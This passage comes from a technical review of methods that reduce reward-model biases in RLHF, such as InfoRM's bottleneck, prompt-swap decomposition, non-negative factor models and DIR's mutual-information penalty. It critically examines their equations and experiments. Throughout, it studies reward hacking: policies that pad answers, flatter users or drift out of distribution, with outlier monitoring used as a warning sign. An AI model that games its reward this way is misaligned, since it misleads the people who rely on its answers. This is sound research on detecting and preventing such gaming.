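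Eisenstein also holds that no definition of spuriousness works without knowledge of the task, but doesn't treat all correlations alike. We can easily imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but not reviewers who use "amazing" as a complaint, so the link between "pizza" and positive reviews is easier to call spurious. Such knowledge is often uncontroversial, and developers can use it to build tests that nearly everyone would agree on. It helps less in deciding whether a third paragraph of accurate background is worth the time it takes to read. Two careful annotators may disagree about that, and a reward model that gives a single score can't match both judgments.

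## Can irrelevant information be filtered out without naming it?

An information bottleneck doesn't need a list of irrelevant features, which is useful if developers can't agree on one. The reward model compresses each answer into a small, noisy summary before scoring it, and training penalizes all the information in the summary. This should remove details that don't help predict people's choices. Length can remain because it does help predict those choices and nothing in the method marks it as unwanted.

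### How InfoRM compresses an answer

InfoRM, which Miao and colleagues introduced in 2024, places a bottleneck between the language model and the score. Let $X$ be the text of a preference pair, $S$ the network's summary of it and $Y$ the label. Training tries to maximise

$$I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S \mid Y).$$

The first term is the information that the summary carries about the label. The second is the information it carries about the text beyond what the label already reveals, and $\beta$ is the price of that extra information. (This $\beta$ is separate from the one that penalises a policy for drifting.)

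Nobody can compute these quantities directly for long texts, so Miao and colleagues maximise a lower bound instead. The network builds the summary from the text alone, so $I(X;S \mid Y)$ equals $I(X;S) - I(S;Y)$. Replacing $I(X;S \mid Y)$ with the larger $I(X;S)$ can only lower the objective. Any rule that predicts the label from the summary gives a lower bound on $I(S;Y)$, and using the Bradley-Terry model as that rule produces the usual ranking loss. Finally, $I(X;S)$ is at most the average KL divergence between the distribution of summaries for a given text and any fixed distribution, for which InfoRM uses a standard normal.

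The summary of an answer is a short list of random numbers, 128 of them in the best-performing version. For each number, the network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\tau$, then draws $s = \mu + \tau\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is standard normal noise. A small second network $g$ turns the list into a score. With $s_c$ and $s_r$ as the summaries of the chosen and rejected answers, the loss is

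$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(g(s_c)-g(s_r)\big) + \beta\,(\mathrm{KL}_c + \mathrm{KL}_r),$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_c$ and $\mathrm{KL}_r$ are the divergences of the two summaries' distributions from the standard normal. Each divergence is a sum over dimensions, and one dimension contributes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \tau^2 - 1 - \ln \tau^2\right).$$

If the network outputs $\mu = 0$ and $\tau = 1$ for every text, that dimension is pure noise and its penalty is zero. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the penalty is 0.82 nats for a mean of 1 and 2.32 for a mean of 2. At $\beta = 0.1$, the value that worked best in Miao and colleagues' tests, these penalties add 0.08 and 0.23 to the loss. Guessing the label gives a loss of 0.69, so precise values in a dimension reduce the total loss only if they clearly improve the network's ranking.

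### The bottleneck pays for any feature that predicts the label

Whether this penalty filters out length depends on how well length predicts the label. Suppose, for simplicity, that the summary of a pair records only which answer is longer, which takes 1 bit. If the longer answer wins 75% of comparisons, that bit carries 0.19 bits about the label and 0.81 bits of other information. At $\beta = 0.1$, recording length raises the original objective by $0.19 - 0.1 \times 0.81 \approx 0.11$ bits. If the longer answer wins only 60% of the time, the bit carries 0.03 bits about the label, and recording length lowers the objective by 0.07 bits.

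The bottleneck selects features by how well they predict the label, whether or not they make an answer better. It might therefore remove a weak preference for length, but it would then also remove an equally weak sign of quality.

Length can also remain in the summary when it combines with other features. In the example from the section on skewed data, annotators cared only about usefulness, but the reward model could recognise the more useful answer in just three pairs out of four. The answer that looks more useful wins 71% of the time if it is longer and 56% of the time if it is shorter. The best summary under the bottleneck objective depends on the text only through this predicted probability, which differs between the two cases, so length still affects the score. A higher $\beta$ makes the summary distinguish less between 71% and 56%, but also less between either figure and 50%.

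The smallest summary that loses no information about a Bradley-Terry label is a single number per answer, the best-fitting score. If part of that score comes from length, a perfect bottleneck keeps that part. Any advantage the bottleneck has over ordinary training must then come from how the network learns from limited data.

Miao and colleagues argue that detail is relevant to human preferences and mere length is not. They found that policies trained with InfoRM produced considerably shorter answers than policies trained with a standard reward model, across a range of datasets. The shorter answers are a real benefit but weak evidence that the bottleneck discarded length, because over-optimised policies often produce repetitive text, and anything that delays over-optimisation will tend to shorten answers. Li and colleagues describe InfoRM as removing spurious information only indirectly,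 and in most of their sycophancy tests it scored between ordinary training and a method that targets a named bias.

### What the 2024 experiments tested

Miao and colleagues first tested InfoRM in the simulations described earlier, in which a "gold" reward model replaces human annotators. The models are small and old by current standards. The gold model was based on Vicuna-7B, a 2023 chatbot, and the policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Pythia. The proxy reward models, trained on the gold model's labels, were no larger than the policy. In some runs, the researchers reversed 25% of those labels to imitate disagreement between people.

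The gold score fell with a standard proxy but kept rising with InfoRM as the proxy, whether or not the labels contained errors. A KL penalty on the policy also made the standard proxy more stable, but coefficients above 0.001 limited the policy's improvement.

The reversed labels had no stated connection to length or style, so they resemble random errors more than a habit shared by labellers. A bottleneck discourages the network from memorising random errors, because storing enough detail to recognise one mislabelled text takes many bits and improves the prediction for only a single pair. The simulation is good evidence that InfoRM resists this kind of memorisation.

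The gold score can't show whether InfoRM removes a bias that the reward model shares with the gold model, even in the run without reversed labels, because the gold model defined quality in these experiments. If the gold model favoured long answers, a policy that wrote longer answers would have earned a higher gold score too.

Miao and colleagues also trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on the human preferences in HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the resulting policies. On requests for help, the policy trained with InfoRM won 54.5% of comparisons against the one trained with a standard reward model, lost 12%, and tied the rest.

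The reward models' own accuracy is more informative. On held-out helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF, it barely changed, from 73.6% to 73.7%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it rose from 40.6% to 46.9%. If the bottleneck had removed a feature that predicts HH-RLHF labels, accuracy on the held-out pairs should have fallen slightly, unless some other improvement offset the loss. The simpler explanation is that InfoRM kept the features that predict people's choices throughout the dataset and dropped details that had helped only with particular training examples.

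### Outliers as a warning sign

The compressed summaries were useful for monitoring a policy during training. Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to flag answers that were excessively cautious, ignored the request or repeated themselves. In InfoRM's summary space, most of the flagged answers lay far from the answers the language model had given before reinforcement learning. In a standard reward model's internal representation, outliers were a much less reliable sign of these flaws.

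The 2024 version measured this drift by grouping the policy's answers into clusters. It multiplied the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest original answer by the number of answers in the cluster, then added up the results. In one run with a standard reward model, this index jumped between training steps 600 and 700. Miao and colleagues proposed stopping training automatically when the index changes by more than ten times its average earlier change.

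Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced the index with a statistical test. They use the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-m)^{\top} C^{-1} (s-m)},$$

where $m$ is the mean and $C$ the covariance matrix of the summaries of answers written before reinforcement learning. This measures distance relative to the usual spread in each direction. If one dimension normally varies by 1 and another, independent of it, by 0.1, a shift of 1 gives a distance of 1 in the first dimension and 10 in the second.

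If the reference summaries follow a multivariate normal distribution, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives a natural cut-off. In 128 dimensions, $D^2$ averages 128 and exceeds 168 only 1% of the time. The Mahalanobis outlier probability is the share of the policy's answers beyond this 1% cut-off, so chance alone would put it near 1%. Miao and colleagues tracked it for four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. With standard reward models, it was low early in training and then rose sharply, while with InfoRM it stayed low.

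They also use the distance $D$ as a penalty during reinforcement learning, so that the policy maximises $r - \gamma D$, where $\gamma$ sets the penalty's strength. The usual KL penalty works token by token, so it can penalise a policy for rewording a sentence even when the meaning stays the same. The new penalty compares the summary of the whole answer with the distribution of reference summaries, so the policy can reword its answer freely as long as the summary stays close to that distribution.

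The table shows GPT-4's verdicts on prompts from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, where reward hacking was worst. In each comparison, the opponent was a policy trained with a standard reward model and a KL penalty.

| Language model | InfoRM alone: wins / losses | InfoRM with distance penalty: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34.9% / 28.4% | 42.8% / 16.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.6% / 32.9% | 45.2% / 20.2% |
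| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.7% / 37.8% | 33.9% / 27.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.1% / 27.3% | 42.1% / 18.8% |

On two of the four models, InfoRM alone lost more often than it won, so the policy still needed a penalty despite the compression. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that some reward hacking remained on these prompts. When both policies used InfoRM and only the penalty differed, the distance penalty beat the KL penalty on helpfulness prompts by 51–62% to 13–17%. On harmlessness prompts the lead was much smaller, at 30–33% to 24–28%.

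The penalty acts on unfamiliar answers, so it can miss biased answers that are familiar. If the reference model already pads its answers, more padding of the same kind may stay well inside the normal range. The penalty can also block real improvements. InfoRM calculates the score from the summary, so the policy can't raise its score without moving the summary, and a large $\gamma$ discourages all such movement.

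### Scoring an answer without its prompt

Another way to find suspect preferences without naming them is to change the prompt. If a reward model has learned to judge whether an answer suits its prompt, its scores should change when the prompt does. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a public reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, by replacing the prompts in its training pairs with random ones. The score gaps between answers stayed centred on their original values.

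Ordinary training allows this because each pair of answers usually appears with only one prompt, so the network can learn that one answer beats the other without learning that the prompt matters.

Mao and colleagues split the reward into two parts, $r(x,y) = r_1(x,y) + r_2(y)$. The prompt-free part $r_2$ depends only on the answer, and the prompt-related part $r_1$ is the rest. Many splits are possible, so they use mutual information to choose one. Preferences based on $r_1$ must share no information with the preferences that the whole reward model gives after averaging over plausible prompts. Among the splits that satisfy this and a matching condition on $r_2$, they choose the one that maximizes the entropy of the preferences based on $r_1$. Without the entropy requirement, a useless split in which $r_1$ always favours the same side would also qualify.

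The solution is simple to state. For answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, let $\Delta r(x)$ be the score gap under prompt $x$ and $\Delta r_2$ the prompt-free gap. Then $\Delta r_2$ is the number that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\sigma(\Delta r(x) - \Delta r_2)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

where the average covers the prompts that could have led to these two answers. Once the prompt-free gap is gone, the model has no overall preference between them. The left side falls steadily as $\Delta r_2$ rises, so a program can find the solution by repeatedly halving an interval, without training another network.

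Suppose a reward model scores a detailed answer about freezing rice 3 points higher than a short one, and still scores it 2 points higher when an unrelated question replaces the original. If the two prompts have equal weight, the prompt-free gap is the average, 2.5 points, and only 0.5 points of the original lead depend on the question. If the short answer had instead led by 3 points under the unrelated question, the prompt-free gap would have been zero.

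With more than two prompts, the prompt-free gap generally differs from the average gap. For example, gaps of 10, 1 and 1 average 4, but their prompt-free gap is about 2.1. Mao and colleagues average preferences instead of scores because a few prompts with extreme scores could otherwise outweigh the rest.

Deciding which prompts are plausible is hard. If the language model that wrote the answers is available, it can compute the probability of each answer under each candidate prompt. For other datasets, Mao and colleagues give the original prompt a fixed weight $p$ and divide the remaining weight equally among randomly chosen prompts. How much of the gap counts as prompt-free then depends on $p$. At $p = 1$, all of it does, which they describe as a pessimistic estimate.

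They use the prompt-free gap to choose which pairs the model trains on next. They don't use $r_1$ as the final score, because a simple sum may not describe the reward model accurately. The model trains immediately on pairs whose gap is small or favours the rejected answer. Pairs whose gap already strongly favours the chosen answer go back into the pool for later, up to a limited number of times. The cut-off comes from dividing the gaps in each batch into two clusters and keeping a moving average of the boundary between them.

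This can rebalance the data without anyone mentioning length. A reward model that has begun to favour long answers will have large prompt-free gaps on pairs in which the longer answer won. Training defers those pairs, so the model sees more pairs in which the shorter answer won.

Mao and colleagues tried this on a version of the SHP dataset in which the longer answer won 80% of comparisons. They trained a small Llama model on it and tested the model on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. Reprioritising raised average accuracy from 50.6% to 55.8%. On the hard chat questions, accuracy rose only from 29.8% to 31.1%, so the model still usually preferred the worse answer.

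In a second test, they added copies of half the pairs, with the labels reversed and the prompt changed. If the longer answer had originally won, the new prompt asked for the shortest possible response, and otherwise it asked for the longest. The labels would therefore be contradictory for a model that ignored prompts. With the copies included, ordinary training averaged 46.4% on RewardBench, compared with 52.0% for a model trained without them. Reprioritising raised the average to 51.6%.

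The gains were larger on an ordinary dataset of 300,000 pairs. A reward model built on Llama 3 8B improved from 72% to 82%, while RRM, a method that adds artificial pairs to the data, reached 77%. In a separate test with reward models trained on SHP, choosing the best of 32 answers gave a win rate of 44.7% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8% for the ordinary reward model. These win rates are corrected for length, so longer answers alone are unlikely to explain the gain.

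A reward model that reads the prompt is clearly an improvement, but a preference that doesn't depend on the prompt isn't necessarily spurious. Consistency and a lack of toxicity make an answer better whatever the question was. A preference for sycophancy is spurious, yet whether an answer agrees with the user depends on what the user said. Much of the reward for agreement will therefore fall in the prompt-related part, which a test based on swapping prompts would treat as legitimate.

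### Looking for a few separate factors

InfoRM's summary is hard to interpret because any number in it may mix several properties. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, try to separate the properties first and then discard the unhelpful ones. Their reward is

$$r(x,y) = \sum_k \theta_k(x,y)\,\Phi_k.$$

Each $\theta_k$ measures how strongly factor $k$ is present in the answer, and $\Phi_k$ is a weight shared by all answers. The model has 1,024 factors, and neither the strengths nor the weights can be negative. No factor can therefore lower a score, so none can mask another by cancelling its contribution.

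Both sets of numbers are random, as in InfoRM, but they follow Weibull distributions, which produce only positive values. A KL penalty pulls them towards a prior that favours small values. Ideally, a few factors explain each answer, and the weights of spurious factors shrink to zero.

Duan and colleagues used 40,000 preference pairs to train a reward model built on Google's Gemma 2B. It averaged 72.5% on RewardBench, compared with 64.5% for ordinary training. InfoRM reached 71.2%, so most of the gain doesn't seem to require separate factors.

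The effect on length looks much stronger when judged by correlation, but the accuracy results do not support that impression. On the Hard split of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the longer or more formatted style, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.488 to 0.123.

| RM-Bench split | Ordinary training | Non-negative factors |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 76.4% | 82.9% |
| Normal | 61.7% | 62.1% |
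| Hard | 33.6% | 36.3% |

A model that relied less on style should improve on Hard and lose some of its advantage on Easy. Instead, the Easy score rose more than the Hard score, and Hard remained far below chance. In the rough model from the section on surface features, the estimated effect of style, averaged over the two splits, was 0.93 before and 1.07 after. By this measure, the new reward model relies on style at least as much as the old one.

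The correlation could have fallen because other differences between scores grew, even if a longer answer still gains as many points as before. Accuracy on the safety questions rose from 75.1% to 86.5%, and the new model may score safe and unsafe answers further apart.

In the 2025 tests by Miao and colleagues, InfoRM raised overall RM-Bench accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.2 points. That average could combine a gain on the Hard split with a nearly equal loss on the Easy split, so it doesn't show whether InfoRM reduced the preference for style.

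Duan and colleagues used GPT-5 to describe what their factors respond to. Similar groups of factors, such as one for safety refusals, appeared across training runs and datasets. Another group responds to step-by-step, list-style guidance, and one factor in it widens the lead of chosen answers over rejected ones. Steps can make instructions easier to follow, so this factor may be partly legitimate. But sparsity alone didn't separate layout that is useful from layout that only looks organised.

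The trained policies improved less than the reported averages suggest. Duan and colleagues report average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 points for two Llama policies over their starting models. However, the starting models' averages include a ninth test, ProcessBench, which is missing from the trained policies' averages. Over the eight shared tests, the gains are about 7.5 and 0.2 points. Most of the larger gain comes from two tests, TriviaQA and RACE.

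Two human experts also compared 50 pairs of answers, preferring the new policy 51% of the time and its starting model 31% of the time. This supports the claim that training helped, but it doesn't show how much an ordinary reward model would have helped.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* separates the representation into two parts. Only the "causal" part is used to compute the score, and an adversarial network discourages the other part from carrying information about the reward. The paper reports less sycophancy and less bias toward length. But the adversarial network alone would push information about length into the causal part, because length helps predict the reward.

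### When compression could help

The best evidence for compression comes from tests with random label errors. When Duan and colleagues corrupted 25% of the labels for a reward model built on Gemma 2 2B, the RewardBench score with ordinary training fell from 75.7% to 67.5%. Their method scored 79.7% with clean labels and 80.6% with corrupted ones. Random errors don't form a compact pattern, so a model penalized for retaining detail is less likely to learn them.

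The same reasoning applies to accidental patterns. A rare phrase may appear in five chosen answers and no rejected ones by chance. An ordinary network can learn to reward the phrase, and a policy may later learn to repeat it constantly. Storing the phrase would improve only a few predictions, so a bottleneck may exclude it.

Compression could also remove a preference for length when the reward model recognises quality well. If annotators care only about usefulness and the model always identifies the more useful answer, recording length increases the compression penalty without improving the predictions. Stronger language models should come closer to this because they recognise more of what makes an answer good. The benefit disappears if annotators favour length for its own sake, because length then helps predict the label even when the model recognises quality perfectly.

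Preferences inherited from the original language model are a more speculative case. If no label depends on whether an answer mentions freedom or love, training pushes the bottleneck to leave that information out of the summary. Researchers could test this by building on Christian and colleagues' comparison of Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models. They could train both kinds again with a bottleneck, on the same data, and see whether the gap between them closes with fewer preference pairs.

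## Can a named bias be removed by minimising mutual information?

An information bottleneck can keep information about response length because length helps predict people's choices. A developer who already suspects a length bias can instead label length and penalise the reward model for carrying information about that label. Li and colleagues presented one such method, DIR ("Debiasing via Information optimization for RMs", where RM means reward model), at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026.

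### Two terms and two bounds

Let $T$ be the text of a pair (the prompt and both answers), $V$ the reward model's verdict on which answer is better, and $b$ a label for the suspected bias, such as which answer is longer. DIR sets out to maximise

$$I(V;T) - \lambda\, I(V;b).$$

The verdict should depend on the text but carry little information about the bias, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between these aims. Nobody can compute either mutual information term exactly for long texts, so Li and colleagues replace each with a bound.

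For $I(V;T)$ they use a lower bound that David Barber and Felix Agakov published in the early 2000s. Let $Y$ be the human label. The text carries $H(Y) - H(Y \mid T)$ of information about it. A predictor $q$ has an average log loss of $H(Y \mid T)$ plus the KL divergence between the true probabilities and its own. That divergence is never negative, so

$$I(Y;T) \ge H(Y) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(Y \mid T)\big].$$

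As in InfoRM, using the Bradley-Terry formula as $q$ turns the expectation into the ordinary ranking loss with its sign reversed. $H(Y)$ doesn't depend on the network, so the bound rises only when the ranking loss falls. For example, if each side of a pair is equally likely to win, $H(Y)$ is 0.69 nats, and an average reward model loss of 0.50 means the text carries at least 0.19 nats of information about the label.

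This derivation replaces the model's verdict with the human label. The mutual information between the text and the human labels is a property of the dataset, so training can tighten the bound but can't increase the information. Training can increase the mutual information between the text and the model's verdicts, but that would be just as high for a model that confidently chose the worse answer every time. The ranking loss ties the model to people's choices. DIR's first term is therefore ordinary training described in terms of information, and anything new in the method comes from the penalty.

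The penalty needs an upper bound, because a small lower bound is compatible with a large true value. Li and colleagues get one in two steps. A reward model turns each answer into a hidden representation $h$ and computes the score from it. If the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$, the verdict depends only on the difference between the two answers' representations, $\Delta h$. The data processing inequality says that processing a signal can't add information to it, so

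$$I(V;b) \le I(\Delta h;b).$$

If $\Delta h$ contains no information about length, neither does the verdict. The converse doesn't hold, because the representation may contain information about length that doesn't affect the score, and DIR penalises that information too.

The second step is the contrastive log-ratio upper bound, which Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, introduced (Pengyu Cheng is also one of DIR's designers). It compares how well $\Delta h$ predicts its own pair's label with how well it predicts the label of a randomly chosen pair:

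$$I(\Delta h;b) \le \mathbb{E}_{\text{own}}\big[\log p(b \mid \Delta h)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{random}}\big[\log p(b \mid \Delta h)\big].$$

The exact mutual information has the average of $\log p(b)$ in place of the last term. Since $p(b)$ is the average of $p(b \mid \Delta h)$ over all pairs, and the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, the replacement subtracts an equal or smaller number. The result is therefore never below the exact mutual information. The two are equal only when $\Delta h$ and $b$ are independent, and both are then zero.

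In practice the choice of bound may matter less than the theory suggests. Cheng and colleagues trained an information bottleneck to recognise handwritten digits and compared several ways of estimating the compression term. Versions of their bound gave error rates of 1.06% to 1.12%, while three lower bounds gave 1.17% to 1.29%.

### Training against a classifier

The true probability $p(b \mid \Delta h)$ is unknown, so DIR trains a small two-layer classifier $q$ to estimate it. For length, Li and colleagues set $b$ to 1 if the chosen answer is longer than the rejected one and to 0 otherwise. They use this relative label because predicting an exact word count from a compressed representation is very hard. Each training step then has four parts:

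1. The reward model reads a batch of $B$ pairs and produces $\Delta h$ for each.
2. With the reward model fixed, the classifier improves its guesses of $b$ from $\Delta h$.
3. The program computes the ranking loss and the estimate
$$\hat{C} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_i \Big[\log q(b_i \mid \Delta h_i) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_j \log q(b_j \mid \Delta h_i)\Big].$$
4. With the classifier fixed, the reward model adjusts its weights to reduce the ranking loss plus $\lambda \hat{C}$.

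The classifier's initial learning rate is 500 times the reward model's, which helps it track changes in the representation. Training took 67 minutes on eight processors, compared with 50 minutes for an ordinary reward model and 75 for InfoRM.

If a batch has two pairs with opposite labels and the classifier gives each true label a probability of 0.9, each pair contributes $\ln 0.9 - \tfrac{1}{2}(\ln 0.9 + \ln 0.1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 9$, so $\hat{C}$ is 1.10 nats. This exceeds 0.69 nats, the most information a binary label can share with any variable. If the classifier gives every label a probability of 0.5, $\hat{C}$ is zero.

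The excess persists in larger batches. Over many balanced pairs, a classifier that is 90% confident and right 90% of the time gives an average bound of 0.88 nats, while the true mutual information is 0.37 nats. Close to independence, the bound is about twice the true value. The target is unchanged because both quantities reach zero together, but $\lambda = 1$ penalises length by more than one nat for each nat of information.

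The estimate can also be too low. Cheng and colleagues prove that the bound holds for the true probabilities and point out that it is not guaranteed for an approximate classifier. (Li and colleagues' appendix states it for any classifier, but the proof there covers only the true probabilities.) An untrained classifier that always answers 0.5 gives an estimate of zero even if $\Delta h$ reveals length perfectly. If the reward model shifts its representation so that the classifier gives each true label a probability of only 0.1, the estimate is −1.10 nats, although the labels are as easy to recover as before, by reversing the classifier's answers. Retraining the classifier at every step keeps the reward model from lowering its penalty this way for long.

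### What does the penalty measure?

The minus sign in DIR's debiasing loss, printed as $-\hat{C}$ in both the equation and the algorithm, is probably a misprint. Training minimises the ranking loss plus $\lambda$ times the debiasing loss, so the minus sign would raise $\hat{C}$ and make length easier to read from the representation. In the experiments, however, a larger $\lambda$ made the reward model less dependent on length. The original algorithm of Cheng and colleagues minimises $\hat{C}$ with a plus sign, as in the steps above.

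The order of the answers matters more. The relative label records whether the *chosen* answer is longer, and $\Delta h$ is the chosen answer's representation minus the rejected one's. Because the chosen answer always comes first, the human label is the same for every pair. The classifier therefore tests whether $\Delta h$ differs between pairs where the longer answer was chosen and pairs where the shorter one was. This makes the penalty conditional on the human label, closer to $I(\Delta h;b \mid Y)$ than to the stated objective.

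The difference is partly an advantage. Strict independence from length would limit accuracy whenever better answers tend to be longer, as in the earlier example of 100 pairs. The conditional version doesn't impose this limit, because a reward model that agrees with every label always picks the first answer, so its verdicts carry no information about length.

But human labels then stand in for true quality, which can hide a bias. In the same example, a reward model that copied the length-favouring judge would match every label. A perfect judge of quality would match 89% of the labels when the longer answer won and 92% when the shorter one won, so its verdicts would appear to depend more on length than the copy's. DIR can discourage a reward model from relying on length more than the labels justify, but its penalty is not guaranteed to remove a preference for length that the annotators share.

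The relative label also weakens the case for mutual information over simple correlation. The argument for mutual information is that it can detect non-linear patterns, such as the earlier reader's approval of only medium-length answers. But the medium answer this reader chooses is the longer of the pair when the other is short, and the shorter when the other is long. The label "longer" or "shorter" therefore carries no information about the reader's choices, and a reward model with the same taste could go unpenalised. For two yes-or-no quantities, zero correlation already implies independence. DIR's advantage over correlation comes from its classifier, which can use non-linear traces of the label across the whole representation.

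A penalty on information has an advantage over a fixed deduction for each word because it works against bias in both directions. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* found that ordinary reward models strongly disfavoured longer answers to mathematics problems, and a fixed deduction would make that worse. DIR penalises both unfairly low and unfairly high scores for longer answers, because a classifier can predict which answer is longer equally well from either.

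### Length: a smaller correlation, not zero

In their main experiment, Li and colleagues trained reward models from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the public Skywork preferences. On RM-Bench, the correlation between length and score was 0.533 with ordinary training and 0.468 with DIR, the lowest of the methods they tested. Length still accounted for 22% of the variation in scores, down from 28%. Some of the remaining correlation may come from formatting or from pooling different prompts, as in the Skywork puzzle, and a classifier trained to guess length does not directly target a preference for formatting.

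The accuracy figures allow a comparison within prompts. The last column of the table below shows the effect of style, estimated with the rough model from the section on surface features and averaged over the Easy and Hard splits.

| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | Estimated effect of style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.2% | 72.3% | 42.8% | 1.20 |
| DIR, $\lambda = 1$ | 88.9% | 73.6% | 47.9% | 1.08 |
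| DIR, $\lambda = 10$ | 74.9% | 71.3% | 64.4% | 0.25 |

At $\lambda = 1$, the setting used for all the main results, the effect of style fell by only about a tenth. The true reduction may be even smaller, because DIR's reported Hard score may be wrong. DIR and a rival method have exactly the same Hard score in the table, 47.88%, and DIR's three splits average 70.1%, although its overall score is listed as 69.35%. If the overall score is right, the Hard score was nearer 45.5%.

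At $\lambda = 10$, the effect of style fell by four fifths, while accuracy on the Normal split, where the styles match, fell by only one point. This is the strongest evidence that the penalty works. Li and colleagues call it over-correction, because accuracy on RewardBench peaked at $\lambda = 1$ and was much lower at $\lambda = 10$. But the good and bad answers in RewardBench aren't matched for style, so some of the loss may come from giving up a shortcut that happens to work there. Choosing $\lambda$ on such a test favours a weak penalty. They trained policies only with $\lambda = 1$, so the effect of the stronger penalty on a chatbot is unknown.

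### Did the policies improve?

Li and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct against several reward models, using 20,000 prompts, and tested the resulting policies on nine benchmarks. The averages over all nine clearly favour DIR, but about three quarters of DIR's gain over the starting model comes from TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. The right-hand column shows the averages without TriviaQA.

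| Reward used in training | Average of nine tests | Average without TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 62.8 | 66.6 |
| Public Skywork reward model | 63.3 | 65.1 |
| Fixed deduction per token | 61.4 | 63.1 |
| Separate output for length (PoE) | 63.1 | 65.0 |
| Bu and colleagues' adaptive method | 63.9 | 65.4 |
| InfoRM | 62.8 | 66.8 |
| DIR | 66.2 | 67.5 |

The TriviaQA score rose from 32.6 to 55.9 with DIR, but it also rose to 49.0 with the Skywork model, which has no special treatment for length. Training on general instructions is unlikely to teach that many facts. It more likely changed how the model phrased its answers, and for some reason training with InfoRM didn't produce this change. Without TriviaQA, DIR's lead over InfoRM shrinks from 3.4 points to 0.7. The tables give single scores without error bars, so a gap that small could be due to chance.

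Other methods beat DIR on some tests. On RACE, a reading-comprehension test, the DIR policy's score fell from 66.5 to 62.0, while InfoRM scored 65.2 and the fixed deduction scored 78.9. The Skywork reward model did better on ProcessBench, which asks models to find errors in mathematical reasoning. With a second, less polished starting model, DIR again had the best average (59.3, up from 55.7), but on the MMLU exam questions it scored below every other entry except the Skywork model.

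On IFEval, which tests explicit instructions that include limits on length, the DIR policy's score rose from 72.8 to 78.0, the best of any method. At $\lambda = 1$ the reward model evidently kept the information it needed to reward answers that respect a word limit, which it might fail to do if it couldn't represent length.

Answers also became shorter. On ArenaHard, a set of demanding user requests, the DIR policy averaged 679 tokens, compared with 754 for the starting model and 722 for the policy from Bu and colleagues' method. A large Qwen model acting as judge preferred the DIR policy to the starting model 54.3% of the time. The judge's instructions favoured concise answers, so brevity itself may account for part of that win rate.

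AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the length of the answers, is better evidence. Against a GPT-4 model from late 2023, the DIR policy won 19.7% of comparisons after the adjustment, compared with 13.2% for the Skywork policy and 11.0% for InfoRM. The raw win rates were 31.3%, 29.4% and 25.2%. DIR's wider lead after the adjustment suggests that it depended less on length to win, though the adjustment still cut its win rate by more than a third. With the second starting model, DIR won less often than Skywork before the adjustment (9.5% to 10.2%) but more often after it (5.5% to 3.9%).

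On MT-Bench, DIR won 56.9% of comparisons with the starting model, and InfoRM won 51.9%. The test has only 80 two-turn questions, so the gap is about eight verdicts.

### A planted phrase

Sycophancy is harder to measure than length, so Li and colleagues planted an artificial version of it. They took HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, and put "Yes, you are right." in front of one answer in 20%, 40% or 80% of the pairs. They added the phrase to the chosen answer in 30%, 50% or 70% of those pairs, and to the rejected answer in the rest. They measured accuracy on ordinary test pairs and on pairs with the phrase added to the rejected answer. DIR had the highest accuracy in 21 of the 27 comparisons. InfoRM had the highest in the other six, tying with ordinary training in one of them.

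A reward model can be highly accurate and still be influenced by the phrase. A model that ignored the phrase should be about equally accurate on both kinds of test pair. The table gives both accuracies for the heaviest contamination, with the ordinary pairs first.

| How often the chosen answer had the phrase | Ordinary training | InfoRM | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 86.4 → 79.7 | 86.4 → 84.0 | 87.2 → 86.2 |
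| 50% | 86.3 → 85.3 | 86.3 → 87.5 | 86.2 → 90.3 |
| 30% | 82.3 → 90.7 | 89.5 → 91.9 | 88.0 → 92.2 |

In the top row, the phrase usually appears in the better answer in training and the worse one in testing. DIR succeeds here, losing only 1.0 point where ordinary training loses 6.7. In the bottom row, the phrase appears in the worse answer in both training and testing, so a model that has learned to penalise it scores higher. DIR's 4.2-point rise suggests that it kept some of this learned penalty, and more of it than InfoRM did.

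Across all nine settings, the average absolute shift in accuracy was 3.5 points with ordinary training, 3.0 with DIR and 1.7 with InfoRM. By this measure InfoRM was the least sensitive to the phrase, although DIR was usually more accurate. The comparison is rough because the combined scores in the original table look like averages over two separate groups of test pairs, so some of each shift may come from one group being harder.

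InfoRM may have performed well because compression tends to drop a fixed phrase that is weakly linked to the label. At 70%, the phrase carries only 0.12 bits about the label within the pairs that contain it.

### Bold text and lists

For formatting, Li and colleagues copied a test designed by Zhang and colleagues. They started with 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback whose answers had clearly different ratings. They then added a few pairs in which both answers had the same content and the formatted one won. Bold text accounted for 0.7% of training pairs and lists for 1.4%.

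| | Ordinary training | Added pairs removed | Zhang and colleagues' correction | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold version wins | 89.0% | 49.0% | 50.5% | 51.2% |
| List version wins | 92.5% | 52.5% | 53.0% | 52.0% |

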